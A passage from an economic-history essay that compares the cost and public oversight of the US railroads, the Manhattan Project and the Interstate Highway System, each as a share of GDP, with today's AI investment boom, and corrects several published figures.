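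Federal help for the railroads barely appears in these spending totals. As Thompson notes, the first transcontinental line began as a wartime plan to keep California in the Union. Under the Pacific Railroad Acts of 1862 and 1864, the government lent the builders bonds for each mile they completed, at $16,000 on flat ground, $32,000 on the high plains between the mountain ranges and $48,000 in the mountains. The loans came to about $64.6 million. The companies sold the bonds for cash, and the Treasury paid the interest for thirty years, expecting the companies to repay it. To attract more private money, Congress in 1864 ranked the companies' own mortgage bonds ahead of the government's claim, so private bondholders would be repaid before the government if a line failed.

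Congress also gave railroads land. Under the 1864 Act, a company received ten square miles on each side of the track for every mile it built, in a chequerboard pattern, and the government kept the squares between. Federal grants to all qualifying railroads came to about 131 million acres, more than the area of California. At the government's standard minimum price of $1.25 an acre, that is $164 million, or less than five months of railroad spending at the 1871 rate. The land was worth more once it had a railway next to it, and companies could sell it to settlers or borrow against it long before the railway arrived. In return, the companies carried government freight and troops at reduced rates until 1946.

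Ulmer's figures exclude land, and they include the track built with the loans without showing who lent the money. The programme also looked small next to the federal budget. Federal spending was about $290 million in the 1871 fiscal year, considerably less than the railroads spent. The full $64.6 million of loans, which the Treasury issued over several years, was less than a quarter of that year's budget.

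Some states and cities went further than Washington in aiding railroads. Alabama guaranteed railroad bonds at up to $16,000 a mile, and when the Alabama and Chattanooga Railroad defaulted in 1871, the state became responsible for its debts. Texas gave railroads about 32 million acres of its own land. Cincinnati's voters, worried about losing trade to Louisville, approved a city-owned line to Chattanooga that cost about $18 million, and the city kept it until 2024. Aid came in so many forms, including cash, guarantees, shares and free station sites, that any total is open to dispute.

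Most of the construction money came from private sources, but calling the railroads "private" understates how much risk the public took on. Land-grant lines made up less than a tenth of the eventual network, but they included the long western routes that private lenders were least willing to finance alone. Public bodies took much of the loss if one of those lines failed, and they gave companies the legal power to take private land along the route. The federal loans were repaid nearly in full, with interest, by the early 1900s, but Alabama's taxpayers fared much worse than the federal government.

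### Control after the boom

No American body reviewed proposed railways as Parliament did in Britain. A company needed a state charter, but by the 1870s many states issued one to anybody who filed the right papers, and no one compared rival routes or turned down a line because the country had enough. Congress had some say over the companies that took federal aid, but used it badly. The directors of the Union Pacific hired their own construction company, Crédit Mobilier, at inflated prices, and sold its shares cheaply to members of Congress. The House censured two members in 1873, four years after the line had opened. One of Thompson's interviewees describes the railroad men of the period as constantly trading favours with "friends" among politicians, bankers and businessmen.

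States were the first to regulate railroad prices. Midwestern farmers often had no alternative if the one railroad within reach raised its charges. Between 1871 and 1874, Illinois, Iowa, Minnesota and Wisconsin set maximum rates or created commissions with the power to do so. Railroads and grain-elevator owners argued in court that the states were taking their property without due process. In *Munn v. Illinois* (1877), a case about Chicago grain elevators, the Supreme Court held that a state could regulate private property if its owner had put it to a use in which the public had an interest. The Court upheld the railroad laws in companion cases the same day. Railroad spending in 1877 was $117 million, little more than a quarter of its 1871 peak.

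In 1886 the Supreme Court ruled in the *Wabash* case that a state could not regulate rates on journeys that crossed its borders, which made up much of the traffic. Congress responded with the Interstate Commerce Act of 1887, which required "reasonable and just" rates, banned secret rebates to favoured customers, and created the Interstate Commerce Commission (ICC) to hear complaints. But the Act did not clearly let the ICC replace a rate it found unreasonable, and in 1897 the Court decided that the ICC could not. The railroads won fifteen of the sixteen rate cases that reached the Court between 1887 and 1905.

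Meanwhile the industry became more concentrated. By the early 1900s seven financial groups controlled two-thirds of the mileage, according to Princeton CITP, which also attributes the Sherman Antitrust Act of 1890 largely to fear of the railroads' monopoly power. The Hepburn Act of 1906 finally allowed the ICC to replace an unreasonable rate with a maximum of its own and to prescribe how railroads kept their accounts. A 1910 law let the ICC suspend a rate increase before it took effect.

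Federal regulation came 16 years after railroad investment peaked as a share of GDP in 1871, and effective regulation came 35 years after. In dollars, investment peaked much later. It reached $714 million in 1910, the highest in any year before the First World War and 47% above the 1871 level after adjustment for construction costs. Ulmer dates the peak of his five-year average to 1911. In dollar terms, the Hepburn Act arrived during the railroads' biggest investment boom, which took only about 2% of GDP because the economy had grown so much.

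Whether regulation then ended that boom is disputed. The historian Albro Martin argued in *Enterprise Denied* (1971) that the ICC deprived the railroads of capital by refusing rate increases while their costs were rising. The timing partly supports him, since the ICC turned down a general increase in 1911 and spending had fallen to $281 million by 1915. But spending held up until 1913, and a recession followed. Ulmer attributes the industry's longer decline mainly to builders having laid track far ahead of demand. A line that was nearly empty when it opened could carry much more traffic with a few extra locomotives and sidings, so the railroads would have needed less new capital per dollar of business under any regulator. Each extra dollar of yearly output needed $3.10 of net investment between 1880 and 1900, but only $1.38 between 1900 and 1920.

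Workers also had leverage by 1916. The government had used troops to break the national strikes of 1877 and 1894, but that year, with war orders filling the lines, four railroad unions threatened a nationwide strike. Within days, Congress passed the Adamson Act, which gave train crews the eight-hour standard day that the companies had refused.

The government took direct control only in wartime. By late 1917 loaded freight cars were backing up for miles outside the eastern ports, and on 28 December President Wilson placed the railroads under a federal administration. It pooled equipment, raised wages and increased freight rates by a quarter. The owners kept their property and received a guaranteed rent equal to their average operating income over the three previous years. Federal operation lasted until 1 March 1920 and cost the Treasury more than $1 billion, far more than the Pacific railroad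 loans.

The Transportation Act of 1920 returned the railroads to their owners with new conditions. For the first time, a company needed the ICC's permission to build or abandon an interstate line. British companies had needed Parliament's permission to build since the earliest railways, but Congress introduced a similar requirement about four years after the American network had reached its greatest length.

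### Couplers and brakes

Accidents killed 2,727 American railroad workers in the year to June 1893, or one in every 320 employees, and injured nearly 32,000. Among train crews, one in 115 died, many of them while joining cars together. To do this, a brakeman usually stood between two cars as they met, guided an iron link into a socket by hand and dropped a pin through it. Once the train was moving, he might have to run along the roofs, turning a brake wheel on each car.

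Better equipment had existed for twenty years. In 1869 George Westinghouse patented an air brake that the driver could work from the locomotive, and in 1873 Eli Janney patented a coupler that locked on contact. Companies put them on passenger trains much sooner than on freight trains. Freight cars travelled all over the country on other companies' lines, and an automatic coupler was of little use if the next car had a different kind. A railroad that re-equipped its cars alone would have paid the full cost for a fraction of the benefit. It also had little to fear from lawsuits by injured workers, because courts generally held that a man who took a dangerous job had accepted its risks.

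The Safety Appliance Act of 1893 dealt with both problems. Every railroad in interstate commerce had to fit couplers that joined automatically and did not require anyone to go between the cars, and each train had to have enough cars with air brakes for the driver to control its speed. A worker hurt by equipment that violated the act no longer lost his claim merely because he had known about it and kept working. The fine was $100 for each violation. Congress gave the railroads nearly five years to comply, until January 1898, and the ICC extended the deadline to August 1900 at their request.

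An appeals court ruling nearly made the law requiring automatic couplers ineffective. In August 1900 a brakeman named Johnson had to couple a locomotive to a dining car in Utah. Both had automatic couplers, but they were of different makes and would not lock together, so he went between the vehicles and lost his hand. The appeals court found that the Southern Pacific had complied because both vehicles had the required device. The Supreme Court reversed this ruling in 1904, holding that the couplers had to work with each other, the only reading under which the law would have protected Johnson.

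There is no agreed total for what the companies spent on compliance. At an assumed $75 for each of about a million freight cars, the total would be $75 million spread over seven years, equal to about 6% of the industry's 1893 revenue. It would be much larger relative to investment, because the work fell in the worst slump the railroads had known, when they invested only $247 million in the four years from 1895 to 1898. However, companies charged some of the cost to repairs, and air brakes also paid for themselves by allowing longer and faster trains, so it is impossible to isolate the spending that was purely for safety.

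The law clearly reduced the accidents it addressed. Coupling killed about 430 workers in the year to June 1893 and about 170 in 1902, and injuries from it fell from more than 11,000 to under 3,000, although the workforce had grown by over a third. Other dangers grew with the traffic. Railroad accidents killed 4,534 workers in the year to June 1907, or one in every 369, a rate only slightly lower than in 1893. In 1908 Congress made interstate railroads liable for injuries caused by their negligence, and in 1911 it gave federal inspectors the power to take a locomotive with an unsafe boiler out of service. Britain's railway inspectors had never had the power to close a dangerous line that was already open.

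## The Manhattan Project, public money that few in Congress could see

The Manhattan Project cost about 0.4% of American GDP in its peak year, less than a tenth of the railroads' share in 1871. The federal government paid for all of it, owned the plants and was the only customer for what they made. Even so, few members of Congress knew before August 1945 what the money was for.

### What $2 billion bought

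An atomic bomb needed one of two fuels, uranium-235 or plutonium, and in 1942 nobody knew how to make either in quantity. Uranium-235 makes up only 0.7% of natural uranium and behaves chemically like the rest, so engineers had to separate it by weight. They built three plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, each using a different method. K-25 pumped a uranium gas through barriers with tiny holes, which lighter molecules passed through slightly more easily. Y-12 used magnets to bend the paths of charged atoms, and S-50 used heat. At Hanford in Washington State, reactors turned ordinary uranium into plutonium. Scientists at Los Alamos, New Mexico, designed the bombs.

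The table breaks down the project's costs by site and between plant and operations, in millions of dollars of the time, up to the end of 1945. The figures come from *The New World* (1962), by Richard Hewlett and Oscar Anderson, the official historians of the Atomic Energy Commission. Stephen Schwartz's *The Costs of the Manhattan Project*, published by Brookings, uses them for the breakdown by site, and *The price of the Manhattan Project* (2013), by the historian Alex Wellerstein, gives their split between plant and operations.

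| Site or item | Total ($m) | Share | Plant ($m) | Operations ($m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oak Ridge: K-25 | 512 | 27% | 458 | 54 |
| Oak Ridge: Y-12 | 478 | 25% | 301 | 177 |
| Oak Ridge: S-50 | 16 | 1% | 11 | 5 |
| Oak Ridge: laboratory, headquarters, utilities | 183 | 10% | 113 | 70 |
| Hanford | 390 | 21% | 340 | 50 |
| Uranium and other special materials | 103 | 5% | 21 | 83 |
| Los Alamos | 74 | 4% | 37 | 37 |
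| Other research and development | 70 | 4% | 63 | 6 |
| Government overhead | 37 | 2% | 23 | 15 |
| Heavy water plants | 27 | 1% | 16 | 11 |
| Total | 1,890 | 100% | 1,382 | 508 |

Oak Ridge and Hanford received $21 for every dollar that went to Los Alamos. Wellerstein concludes that the project was arguably more a feat of industrial production than of science, and that Germany never came close to a bomb because it never reached the industrial stage.

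The "plant" column, 73% of the total, is the closest match to capital spending in these accounts. Hewlett and Anderson did not define the term. Wellerstein guesses that it covers construction and large one-off purchases, while "operations" covers wages, electricity and other daily costs. But the plant column also includes nearly all the spending on outside research, which a company today would mostly count as operating spending. Without that research, plant falls to about 70% of the total.

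Much of the money went to pursuing several methods at once, because nobody could be sure which would work. The project spent about $1 billion on three ways of enriching uranium and another $390 million on plutonium. It also built heavy water plants in case graphite failed in the Hanford reactors, but hardly used their output during the war. Some of the enrichment plants ran only briefly. The Army closed S-50 in September 1945 and most of Y-12 by the end of 1946, while K-25 ran until 1964.

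Brookings divides the project's cost up to August 1945, $20 billion in 1996 dollars, by the four bombs the project had produced and gets $5 billion each. That average is far more than an additional bomb would have cost, because the plants could keep making fuel.

The usual total also leaves out the aircraft. The Army Air Forces spent $76 million in 1996 dollars modifying 46 B-29 bombers and training their crews, which would add little to the total. But Wellerstein estimates that the whole B-29 fleet cost $2.5 billion at wartime prices (3,970 aircraft at about $640,000 each), more than the bomb itself, even without the cost of developing the plane.

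### Correcting the 0.9% figure

Tunguz's table lists the Manhattan Project at 0.9% of GDP in 1945. American GDP that year was about $228 billion, and 0.9% of that is about $2 billion, the cost of the entire project. The figure therefore divides several years of spending by one year's output, so it is neither the project's peak-year share of GDP nor its average share.

Calculating a proper peak-year share requires spending figures for each year, and the sources disagree on which year was the peak. Brookings names 1944, but adds that the yearly costs of each facility are apparently unknown. A monthly series from the data company Statista peaks in mid-1944 and totals $2.19 billion by the end of 1946. Stine's 2009 report for the Congressional Research Service (CRS), *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs*, puts the peak in 1946, at 0.4% of GDP and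 1.0% of federal outlays.

Stine's two percentages cannot both be right for 1946. Federal outlays had fallen to about $55 billion in that fiscal year, so 1% would be $550 million, or about a quarter of 1% of GDP. In 1944, outlays were about $91 billion and GDP was about $225 billion, so 1% of outlays was about $0.9 billion, or 0.4% of GDP. The percentages therefore fit 1944 well, and the date in the report looks like a mistake.

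Spending was therefore about $0.9 billion in 1944. The cumulative totals to the end of 1945 and 1946 imply that spending was about $1 billion in 1942, 1943 and 1945 combined, and about $300 million in 1946. Spending averaged 0.2% of GDP over the five years. Tunguz's 0.9% is more than twice the true peak and more than four times the average.

The $36 billion in the same row is also the cost of the whole project. It is $2 billion multiplied by 18 to account for the rise in consumer prices since 1945. The correct figure for a single year would be about $16 billion.

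Scaled by GDP, the same $2 billion becomes about $270 billion, because the American economy is now about 134 times as large in dollars as it was in 1945. Most of the gap between that figure and the $36 billion from adjusting for consumer prices comes from economic growth, since real output has grown about tenfold. Adjusting with the GDP deflator, which has risen more slowly than consumer prices, would put the cost at about $27 billion.

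The choice of price index also changes the estimate a good deal. Stine used the GDP price index and put the project's cost at about $22 billion in 2008 dollars, roughly ten dollars for each wartime dollar. Wellerstein used an index of production workers' pay, because most of the work was construction, and got $30 billion in 2012 dollars, nearly sixteen for each wartime dollar. Prices rose only about 6% between 2008 and 2012. The rest of the difference is because wages have grown faster than prices since the war.

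A popular figure for Oak Ridge's electricity use is also far too high. A reader of Wellerstein's article cited a claim that the site used a seventh of all electricity generated in the United States. Wellerstein replied that the physicist Cameron Reed had found the records, and that the true figure was closer to 0.9%.

### A small item in the war budget

At its peak, the project took about 1% of federal spending. Its share of the cost of the whole war was slightly smaller. In a comment on Wellerstein's article, the nuclear historian Stan Norris compared the project's $2 billion cost with a Pentagon figure of $288 billion for the war, and Wellerstein calculated the share as 0.7%.

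The United States spent more on some other weapons than on the bomb. In 1996 dollars, Brookings puts spending on tanks at $64 billion, over three times the cost of the bomb up to August 1945, and spending on small arms, excluding ammunition, at $24 billion. The project looks larger when compared with a narrower category of spending. The Army Service Forces, which bought most of the Army's equipment apart from aircraft, took delivery of $68.8 billion of goods during the war, according to its *Statistical Review*. The Manhattan Project's cost up to the end of 1945 equalled 2.7% of that.

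Federal spending in 1944 was more than 40% of GDP, so the Manhattan Project's 0.4% of GDP was only 1% of the budget. In Stine's comparison, Apollo also took 0.4% of GDP, but that was 2.2% of the budget because peacetime federal spending was a much smaller share of GDP.

Stine made this comparison because some policymakers wanted a "Manhattan Project" for energy. Federal research on energy technology had cost $118 billion in 2008 dollars over 35 years, more than five times as much as the Manhattan Project. But it averaged $3 billion a year, against $4 billion for the Manhattan Project, and its annual spending peaked at 0.1% of GDP and 0.5% of federal outlays. Energy research is therefore the largest of Stine's three programmes by total spending and the smallest by average yearly spending.

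Stine doubted that money alone explained the success of the two earlier programmes. The bomb project had a single goal, a wartime enemy who might build one first, and a government that would use the product itself. Energy research had several goals that sometimes conflicted, and its products had to sell to private customers. The AI buildout resembles energy research in that its builders need paying customers.

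### How the money got through Congress

The Constitution forbids the Treasury to pay out money that Congress has not appropriated. The Manhattan Project stayed within this rule, but the War Department hid it inside larger funding requests, so members voted for the money without knowing its purpose.

In *Memorandum for the Secretary of War*, written in February 1945, Under Secretary of War Robert Patterson described how the project was funded. The money came from the Army Corps of Engineers' appropriations and from a fund he supervised called "Expediting Production". When the War Department needed more, officials told a House subcommittee in secret session, in general terms, that the project was the reason for the large sums under those two headings. General George Marshall, the Army's chief of staff, also testified off the record.

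In February 1944 Secretary of War Henry Stimson, Marshall and Vannevar Bush, the government's chief science adviser, told the Speaker of the House and the majority and minority leaders about the bomb. Stine describes the result as essentially a "blank check", and quotes accounts by General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, and others that the leadership "remained completely in the dark". Those accounts fit the rest of Congress better than the three men at the meeting.

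Members of Congress who tried to find out more learned very little. Senator Harry Truman chaired a committee investigating waste in war production, which decided to visit the Hanford site, but the War Department refused. Early in 1944, Albert Engel, a member of the House subcommittee that handled the Army's money, insisted on inspecting the project because he had heard stories of waste, but Patterson talked him out of it.

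By then, the project's existence could not be kept secret. Patterson noted that it employed 120,000 people, and members of Congress heard from their constituents about extravagant housing and other supposed waste. He wrote of "growing restlessness and impatience" in Congress over the project's size and cost.

In February 1945 Patterson asked another House subcommittee for permission to move other War Department money into the Expediting Production fund. He told its members that the project was highly secret, that the President had ordered it and that it was very important to winning the war. When they asked, he said it had cost $1.2 billion, nearly two-thirds of what it would cost by the end of that year. He declined to answer several other questions, and the subcommittee raised no objection.

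Engel was angry when he heard this. At a meeting on 24 February with Patterson, Groves and two other congressmen, he said he had a duty to ask what the War Department was buying and would demand an investigation unless he learned more. Patterson said he did not know the nature of the project himself, and rebuked Engel for dictating a letter about it to a stenographer.

Engel had some bargaining power because the House was due to debate the subcommittee's report four days later, and a public quarrel would have drawn attention to the project. The other two, friendlier congressmen suggested showing him how much had been spent on land, roads, housing and industrial buildings. Patterson recommended doing so to satisfy him "for the time being". He also proposed that congressional leaders choose two senators and two congressmen of proven discretion to see the main sites. By the time Engel and four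 other members of the House Appropriations Committee visited Oak Ridge that May, the government had committed most of the money.

Congress could legally refuse the funds throughout the project, but its members could not judge whether the work was worth the cost. Refusing in wartime would also have blocked what the Army called its most important work. Private railway promoters in Britain had to reveal far more to get a bill through Parliament, including their routes and their subscribers' names.

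The President, by contrast, had close control. Franklin Roosevelt gave provisional approval for building the bomb in January 1942 and final approval that December. A small group of officials he chose set general policy, and the Army ran the project through Groves. What Truman knew about the project depended on his office. As a senator he could not get his committee into Hanford, and as vice-president he still knew almost nothing about the bomb. He learned the details in April 1945, after Roosevelt died and he became president, and he decided to use the bomb less than four months later.

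Executive control also failed to hold the project to its first cost estimate. That estimate, for 1942 to 1944, was about $148 million, according to Stine, and the final cost was fifteen times that. No outsider was in a position to ask why. Congress got a regular say only with the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which transferred the work to a civilian commission and created a joint congressional committee to oversee it.

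People outside government had even less leverage than Congress. The Army took the land at Oak Ridge and Hanford by compulsory purchase and gave residents weeks to leave. Workers were the exception, because the war had made labour scarce. Patterson admitted to a good deal of trouble in recruiting, and the Army's medical staff set up a prepaid health plan at Oak Ridge partly to attract workers and reduce absences. Workers could get better conditions, but they could hardly bargain over what they were making, because almost none of them knew what it was.

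### Safety spending during the war

The Manhattan Project is unusual in having a budget figure for safety, although the figure covers only part of the work. Groves commissioned the classified, multi-volume *Manhattan District History* in late 1944, according to the US Energy Department's scientific information office (OSTI). In the volume on accident prevention, the Manhattan District (1947), the Army organisation that ran the project, estimated the cost of the safety programme at $2.8 million, or a dollar per employee per month. That is about 0.15% of the project's spending to the end of 1945.

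The estimate leaves out Los Alamos, fire protection and medical services. A medical volume by the Manhattan District (1946) gives costs for most sites up to mid-1946. Medical services at the Oak Ridge plants and laboratory, at Hanford and at a polonium plant in Ohio cost about $4.8 million. The town hospital and clinics at Oak Ridge, and the medical service for Hanford's construction camp, cost another $4.6 million after fees.

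The total is about $12 million, or 0.6% of the project's cost. A stricter count would lower the share to 0.4% by leaving out the two town services, since work such as setting a child's broken arm does not prevent harm from the bomb project. Both figures are too low because the accounts combine research on radiation hazards with other research at the same universities and do not separate the cost of shielding from the cost of the plants.

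Radiation was the least familiar danger. The Manhattan District found that existing knowledge of safe exposures was "not well-founded", so it set its own limits and paid for research to check them. Hanford's workers carried two pocket meters and a badge of photographic film that darkened with exposure, and managers rotated people out of the areas with the most radiation. Other sites used blood and urine tests.

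The rules for ordinary accidents resembled those of a large construction firm. Every main contractor with 1,000 or more workers had to employ a full-time safety engineer. The Army had 72 safety staff of its own at the peak, including inspectors and clerks. This staff advised the officers in charge of each site, who remained responsible for accidents.

The project's safety record was good by the standards of the time. The Manhattan District calculated that its injury rate was 62% below that of comparable private industry, and the project received an award from the National Safety Council in December 1945, according to the Nuclear Museum. Accidents at Oak Ridge and Hanford killed 62 workers, 54 of them in construction, and disabled 3,879 between January 1943 and June 1945. About half of the project's roughly 500,000 workers were in construction, according to Wellerstein (2015), *How to die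 at Los Alamos*. Assuming a 48-hour week, the deaths amount to roughly one worker in 3,700 a year, compared with one in 320 on American railroads in 1893.

The comparison with private industry makes the project's safety record look a little too good. The Army's weapons factories had fewer injuries per hour worked than the Manhattan District's operating plants in each year from 1943 to 1945. The official record also excludes Los Alamos, where the Nuclear Museum, using a list that Wellerstein found, reports 24 deaths between 1943 and September 1946. Two were scientists who died of radiation after accidents with bomb material, and one was a child who drowned in a pond.

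Injury statistics from 1945 also could not include illnesses that take decades to develop. The Manhattan District wrote in 1946 that its methods gave Hanford's workers complete protection, long before anyone could have known whether that was true. People living outside the site had no radiation badges. Hanford's plants released large amounts of radioactive iodine into the air in their first years, and residents downwind learned this only in 1986, when the Energy Department published the records.

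The Army recognised that secrecy made safety work harder. The Manhattan District acknowledged that security had removed some of the normal outside pressure to prevent accidents, though it thought its own programme had made up for this. Security also restricted what the sites could tell each other, so some medical researchers repeated work that others had already done.

### The clean-up bill

The project's largest safety problem emerged later, and none of the headline comparisons includes it. Making plutonium produced highly radioactive liquid waste, which engineers at Hanford stored in underground steel tanks as a temporary measure. Dozens of the tanks later leaked. Stine writes that neither the Manhattan Project nor Apollo paid much attention to the environmental effects of their technology.

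Since 2019, the Energy Department has estimated that the remaining clean-up at Hanford will cost $300 billion or more. That is over eight times the inflation-adjusted cost of the entire Manhattan Project, $36 billion, and it does not cover Oak Ridge or Los Alamos. However, most of the waste dates from the Cold War. Hanford had three reactors during the war, added six afterwards, and made plutonium until the 1980s. There is no agreed way to divide the clean-up cost between the two periods. Even if only a tenth of it came from the war years, that would be about $30 billion, nearly as much as the project itself cost.

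*Atomic Audit* (1998), a study of all American nuclear weapons spending by Schwartz and his colleagues, includes waste and clean-up. *Nuclear Reckoning*, a review of the book in Issues in Science and Technology, gives the total for 1940 to 1996 as $5.48 trillion in 1996 dollars, or 29% of all military spending in those years. The Manhattan Project made up about 0.4% of the $5.48 trillion.

Congress has more control over the clean-up than it had over the construction. It votes openly each year on Hanford's clean-up budget, now about $3 billion. Twelve years of spending at that rate would equal the cost of the wartime project, adjusted for inflation.

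## The Interstate Highway System, an earmarked tax and a size that varies twentyfold

American governments spent about 0.5% of GDP on building the interstate highways in 1964, the peak year, slightly more than the Manhattan Project's peak share. Published figures for the interstates range from 0.1% to 2.0% of GDP. Most of the money came from fuel taxes that Congress had reserved for roads, so the programme did not have to compete for general revenue every year, though residents of several cities still stopped parts of it.

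### Three figures for one project

The blog poppastring puts the cost of the interstates at over $600 billion in today's money, or roughly 0.10% of GDP a year since 1956. Van Nieuwerburgh's March draft gives an average of 1.6% for 1956–1973, without citing a source. Tunguz gives 2.0% for 1964.

Official records are detailed enough to check all three. The Federal Highway Administration's *Highway Statistics Summary to 1985* separates capital spending on the interstates from that on other roads. The agency's *Total Disbursements for Highways, by Function* gives yearly totals for every road and every level of government. The table shows these sums as shares of GDP, which was about $685 billion in 1964.

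| What the figure counts | 1964 ($bn) | Share of GDP, 1964 | Average share, 1956–1973 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interstates: land, engineering and construction | 3.4 | 0.5% | 0.4% |
| All roads: land, engineering and construction | 8.2 | 1.2% | 1.1% |
| All roads: the above plus maintenance | 11.3 | 1.7% | 1.6% |
| All roads: the above plus administration, police, interest and debt repayment | 13.7 | 2.0% | 2.0% |

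Tunguz's 2.0% matches the bottom row, and so does his dollar figure. Consumer prices have risen about 10.4-fold since 1964, so $13.7 billion then is equivalent to the $142 billion in his table. His figure therefore includes county road repairs and highway patrols. It also counts some roads twice, once when a state built them with borrowed money and again when it repaid the loan. Spending on the interstates alone would be about $36 billion in today's prices.

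The interstates peaked in 1964, but roads as a whole peaked earlier. On the widest count the peak was 1958, at 2.1%. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), using a somewhat different definition, found a peak of almost 2% in 1959, as Transport Topics' *CBO Tracks Decline in Infrastructure Investment* reported.

Van Nieuwerburgh's 1.6% matches spending on construction and maintenance for all roads. His other historical figures and his AI projection are for investment, so the comparable highway figure would be 1.1% for all roads or 0.4% for the interstates.

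The 0.10% figure is too low for a different reason: it seems to divide a price-adjusted cost by today's GDP. The blog post gives no workings, but $600 billion spread evenly over the 35 years to 1991 is $17 billion a year, or 0.06% of today's $30.5 trillion GDP, and a shorter period would give a higher share. Any calculation of this kind understates the share, because the economy is now more than four times as large in real terms as in 1964. Dividing each year's spending by that year's GDP gives an average of 0.3% even over the longer period 1956–1986. The shares for 1956–1973 add up to 7.3% of one year's GDP, which would be about $2.2 trillion today, nearly four times the blog's total for the whole system.

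### Where to draw the boundary

A figure for a project should count what the project itself paid for, and any figure compared with it should count the same kinds of spending. By that rule, spending on the interstates was 0.5% of GDP in its peak year. Counting every road as part of the interstate programme would be the same mistake as counting every office computer as part of the AI buildout. Even now, interstates make up only 2.6% of the country's lane miles, although they carry 24% of its traffic, according to TRIP's *America's Interstate Highway System at 70* (2026).

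In 1955, the year before the programme started, American governments already spent 1.7% of GDP on roads, so they would probably have spent most of the 2.0% recorded in 1964 without the interstates. The increase of about 0.3 points is less than the 0.5% spent on the interstates themselves, because other road building shrank relative to the economy as the new network grew. The 0.5% measures the size of the project, and the 0.3 points are closer to the extra burden it put on the economy, although nobody can know what road spending would have been otherwise.

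AI ranks below the highways if all highway spending is counted, and above them if only the interstates are. Tunguz's figure for AI in 2024, 1.6% of GDP, is below his 2.0% for the highways but three times the 0.5% spent on the interstates. Epoch AI's narrower figure of 0.8% for early 2026 also falls between the two. *The AI Capex Boom Is Building Twice as Fast as the Housing Boom* (Slok, 2026) puts the hyperscalers' capital spending at 1.4% of GDP in 2025 and expects about 3% a year for 2027–2029. The 2025 figure is below Van Nieuwerburgh's highway average and more than three times the average for the interstates. Poppastring puts AI at 0.40% of GDP, four times the figure given for the highways, but this assumes AI investment of only $1 trillion over ten years, and the interstates actually averaged 0.4% up to 1973.

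Even the officials running the programme had trouble defining what it included. Congress debated a $27 billion network in 1955 and 1956, and by 1991 the estimated cost was $128.9 billion. The Federal Highway Administration's *Part III* (1998) breaks down part of this growth and attributes 52% of that part to higher unit prices. Most of the rest came from costlier land, redesigned roads and extra bridges and junctions. The estimate fell sharply only once, from $133.9 billion to $119.0 billion in 1981, when Congress redefined what counted as completing the system.

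### A tax reserved for roads

President Eisenhower wanted a national network that would not add to the federal deficit. A committee under General Lucius Clay proposed that a federal corporation sell bonds and repay them from fuel taxes, but Congress rejected the plan in 1955. Senator Harry Byrd, chairman of the Senate Finance Committee, was among those who objected to the borrowing.

The Federal-Aid Highway Act of 1956 funded the Interstate network directly from taxes. It set the network's length at 41,000 miles, required national design standards and committed the federal government to paying 90% of the cost. The states paid the rest, and built and owned the roads. Another part of the law created the Highway Trust Fund, which received the federal tax on petrol and several other taxes on vehicles and tyres. Under this pay-as-you-go arrangement, the government could spend only what the fund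 took in on the highways.

The tax was 3 cents a gallon at first and 4 cents from 1959. At the 4-cent rate, the owner of a car that covered 10,000 miles a year at 14 miles to the gallon paid about $29 a year. Revenue grew as people drove more, without any new vote. Congress also authorised money for the interstates 13 years ahead, and states could sign construction contracts before the cash was available.

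The earmarked tax makes budget share a weaker sign of political exposure. If the federal government paid 90% of what state highway departments spent on the interstates in 1964, it spent about $2.9 billion, or 2.4% of federal outlays, similar to Apollo's peak of 2.2%. But cutting highway spending would not have freed money for schools or defence, because the law reserved the tax for roads. Until the late 1960s, the main federal budget total did not include trust funds such as the one for highways. Drivers paid the tax in small amounts at the pump and could see the results, and road builders, car makers and state governments all had reasons to defend the arrangement.

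The earmarked tax did not fully protect interstate spending. Congress spent faster during the 1958 recession, the fund ran short, and spending on the interstates fell from $2.43 billion in 1959 to $2.22 billion in 1960. Congress added the extra cent of tax to make up the shortfall. In late 1966 President Johnson held back $1.1 billion of highway commitments to slow inflation, though interstate spending still rose by 3% the next year. Congress also had to approve new cost estimates, which set each state's share of the money, and several times before 1987 it delayed payments by failing to do so.

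Inflation did more damage than any of these decisions. The tax was set in cents per gallon, and Congress left it at 4 cents until 1983. According to the Congressional Budget Office's *Public Spending on Transportation and Water Infrastructure* (2010), capital spending on all highways fell from $80.2 billion in 1967 to $50.7 billion in 1977, in 2009 dollars. State budgets and cancelled roads also contributed to the fall. The earmarked tax had spared the programme an annual vote on cuts, but keeping up with construction prices required Congress to raise the tax, which it did not do for more than two decades.

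### The revolts in the cities

States proposed the routes, and the federal Bureau of Public Roads approved them and could refuse to pay. The law required states to offer a public hearing when a road would pass through or around a town, but engineers were free to ignore what they heard. Most of the difficulty came in cities, where land was expensive and people lived along the routes. Land purchases made up 13% of the system's total cost.

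The 90% federal share gave states a strong reason to build every planned route. A state that dropped a $100 million urban section saved $10 million of its own money but gave up $90 million in federal funds. Owners could not block a route by refusing to sell, because states could take land by compulsory purchase. The US Department of Transportation estimates that building the interstates displaced more than 475,000 households, over a million people. Federal law did not require proper help with rehousing until 1968.

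In 1959 San Francisco became the first large city to refuse planned freeways. Its Board of Supervisors, the city council, withdrew support for seven of the ten planned, and the state stopped building the Embarcadero Freeway partway along the waterfront. The city could refuse because California needed its agreement to close streets. Few other cities controlled anything the builders needed.

Residents of several Boston neighbourhoods together opposed an eight-lane Inner Belt and the Southwest Expressway that would have fed into it. The state had already demolished homes along the route when Governor Francis Sargent halted the work in 1970, and he cancelled both roads in 1972. The federal cost tables still list $48.6 million for I-695, the planned Inner Belt, in Massachusetts.

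Opponents of I-40 in Memphis won in court. A 1966 law barred federal officials from approving a road through a public park if there was a feasible and prudent alternative. Tennessee planned to run the highway through Overton Park, and in 1971 the Supreme Court ruled in *Citizens to Preserve Overton Park v. Volpe* that the Secretary of Transportation had to follow that law and that judges could check whether he had. The state never built the section. Residents of a Black neighbourhood in Nashville had sued over another stretch of I-40 in 1967, but no similar law protected neighbourhoods. They lost, although the appeals court accepted that the road would harm local businesses, and the state built it.

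Later laws helped highway opponents. The National Environmental Policy Act, in force from 1970, required federal agencies to publish the environmental effects of major projects and the alternatives to them, and courts could stop work if an agency did not. In 1973 Congress let states give up disputed urban sections and claim federal money for public transport instead, which removed most of the financial penalty for refusing a road. Boston spent most of its share on rail, including a new route for its Orange Line.

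The revolts changed where the interstates went more than how large the network became. It reached about 42,800 miles, longer than the 1956 Act had planned. The Federal Highway Administration attributes $5.1 billion of the cost increases, about 4% of the final estimate, to social, economic and environmental considerations. That figure leaves out sections that states never built and the value of the neighbourhoods that survived. Most of the successful refusals combined residents' leverage with a public body's legal power, as did some refusals of permits for data centres.

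### Safety and the Acts of 1966

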